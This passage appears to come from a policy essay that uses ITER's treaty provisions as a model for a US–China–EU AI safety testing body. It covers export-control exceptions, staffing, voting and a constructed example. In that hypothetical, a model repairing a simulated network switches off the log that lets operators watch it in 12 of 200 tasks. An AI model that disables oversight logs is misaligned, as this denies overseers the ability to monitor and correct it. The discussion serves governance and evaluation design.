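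The ITER treaty, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, also requires Members to keep records of the licences they grant and share those records with each other. An AI safety body could keep similar records of downloads of sensitive tests, so that all its members knew who had them.

### The export-control exception

The United States would insist on an exception like ITER's, which lets a member withhold technology that its laws forbid it to export.

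In an AI body, though, members could use the exception to block most transfers, because AI is much closer to what governments want to control. Brookings lists how the US-China dialogue relates to chip controls among the issues still to be settled, along with open models and China's access to American models. According to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, Chinese state media have accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. A broad exception that mostly stopped transfers to China would seem to confirm that accusation.

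Members would need to agree in advance on a short list of things none of them would restrict, such as incident definitions, published tests and warnings of accidents. Each would then have to exempt these in its own sanctions laws, as the EU did for cooperation under the ITER Agreement. National controls could still apply to everything else. Sheehan warns against going further and trading safety promises for looser chip controls, because a country that treated safety as a concession would not work on it seriously. ITER's sanctions exception would carry over well if members protected such a list. Otherwise, a single new regulation could halt the body's work.

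### International staff

ITER's staff assemble parts from rival countries but work for the ITER Organization, not for any supplier. They may not take instructions from any government, and the Members promise not to try to influence them. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* proposes a similar arrangement for AI, based on the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute in Austria that East and West set up during the Cold War. The institute studies subjects such as migration and biodiversity, which involve far fewer secrets than advanced AI.

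An AI body would have more trouble than ITER finding independent experts. Many of the best safety researchers work for the companies whose models it would test, and Chatham House expects a public institute to need pay and conditions that compete with industry's. Ho and colleagues would offer company researchers joint appointments, which would keep them close to the newest systems. But someone who works for both the tester and the company has a conflict of interest. ITER's rule on outside instructions does not clearly cover an employer, so an AI body's version of the rule should name companies as well as governments.

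Either government could also pressure its own citizens, and the others might never know. International staff could safely write tests and run an incident channel, but any work that required direct access to model weights would have to go to national staff.

Article 13 of the ITER treaty, which requires each Member to host a "Field Team" from the ITER Organization on its territory, might be useful to an AI safety body. The body could place small teams in Washington, Beijing and Brussels to watch tests and confirm that they followed the agreed procedure, so the model would not have to leave the country. Governments accepted such teams for magnet factories, but they would be warier of letting them into AI laboratories.

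### Unanimity on major decisions

The veto that protects ITER's small contributors would also reassure China and the United States. Neither is likely to join a body that could change its purpose, members or total budget without that country's consent.

Most of an AI body's decisions would be smaller and more urgent. If all members had to approve each new test, the test might be obsolete before they agreed, and a member whose companies were about to fail it could delay approval. ITER decides lesser matters by weighted vote, but in an AI body with only three members, that would usually mean two against one. Technical staff should decide on tests under rules that the members have approved unanimously. Warnings about serious incidents should go out without a vote.

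Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* prefers Intelsat, the satellite consortium, as the model for a joint project. It expects most of the benefit to come from giving one project a monopoly on AGI and preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The project's votes would matter far more than a testing body's, because they would decide who controlled the technology. ITER's members have never had to agree unanimously on decisions with such high stakes.

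### A constructed example

Suppose the United States, China and the EU set up a Joint Testing Centre to find out whether AI models try to escape their operators' control. This is one of the dangers Sheehan thinks the United States and China could usefully test for together. The hypothetical centre has a small office in Geneva, a three-year term and no power to expel a member. Each member owes 100 credits a year, so the centre receives 300.

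| What members provide | Credits from each member | Who may use it | Closest ITER equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tests and the software to run them | 30 | All members and their companies, free | Generated Intellectual Property |
| Test runs on the member's own computers | 50 | All members receive the scores | Finished components |
| Staff | 20 | The centre | Seconded staff |
| Model weights | None, since they stay with the company | The company, while the centre sends questions and receives answers | Trade secrets |

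A mixed team writes a test in which a model has to repair a simulated computer network. The software records whether the model switches off the log that lets people see what it is doing. The team publishes the software and some sample tasks but keeps 200 other tasks secret. It sends the secret tasks to an American company's newest model, which runs on computers in the United States. The model switches off the log in 12 of the 200 tasks. All three members receive that result, but only the company and the US government see the full record of what the model did, so China learns that the model has a flaw but not how to build it.

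The centre can't be sure which model it has tested, because a company could connect it to a better-behaved version of its system. ITER's staff, by contrast, can measure a magnet when it arrives in France. A field team could watch for substitution. Bucknall and colleagues also describe research on audits whose results outsiders can verify, but those methods are still immature.

#### New sanctions on one member

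In the second year, the United States imposes sanctions on the Chinese institute that writes China's tests. China remains a member, and everyone keeps the tests they already have because the licences are irrevocable. American staff stop sending unpublished material to the institute, which the export-control exception allows. China responds by closing its computers to American test runs.

Suppose each of the two countries had used a fifth of its computing for tests that the other submitted. The centre would then lose 10 credits from each, or 20 of its 300 credits, about 7 percent. The loss is modest mainly because every member runs the tests on its own machines and no chips have to cross a border.

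The loss would be much larger without a protected list in American law. Companies' lawyers would probably advise them not to answer any questions from an office with Chinese employees, as shipowners and banks became cautious about lawful ITER business. The centre would then lose access to American models, which are a large part of what it was set up to test.

Delays would matter more to an AI safety body than they did to ITER. The half-year wait for Russia's magnet did not hold up the reactor, but if a test were delayed that long, the company might already have replaced the model. The EU could shorten the delay by having its own staff run the tests in both countries, if it had not joined the sanctions.

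#### A member that stops contributing

Suppose instead that Congress approves no money for the centre in the second year and the United States delivers nothing. By the end of that year it has provided 100 of the 200 credits it owes. Under ITER's rules it would keep its seat and its veto over the budget, and pay no interest on the debt.

If the United States stopped paying, China and the EU could fill the gap by raising their contributions from 100 credits to 150 each. That would be easier than replacing a missing ITER magnet, but they could not supply access to American models. American companies could still download the published tests for free, so Congress would see little reason to start paying again.

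The centre would need a rule, which ITER lacks, that automatically suspends any member that has delivered nothing for six months. The member would lose its vote and its access to new unpublished tests and to the scores of other countries' models until it made up the missing half-year. The suspension has to be automatic because under ITER's unanimity rules the defaulting member could veto it. A suspended member should still receive incident warnings, since an American accident caused by a missing warning could hurt the other members too.

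The United States would not worry much about losing the tests, because its own institute and companies can write good ones. It would miss Chinese models' test scores more. Sheehan argues that without information about the other side's testing, each government will assume its rival is ignoring safety in order to win. Neither country can produce that information at home, so both would have a reason to keep contributing.

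The EU would be easier to replace as a supplier of tests and computing, but if it stopped contributing, the centre would lose the staff who could still deal with both rivals when one imposed sanctions on the other.
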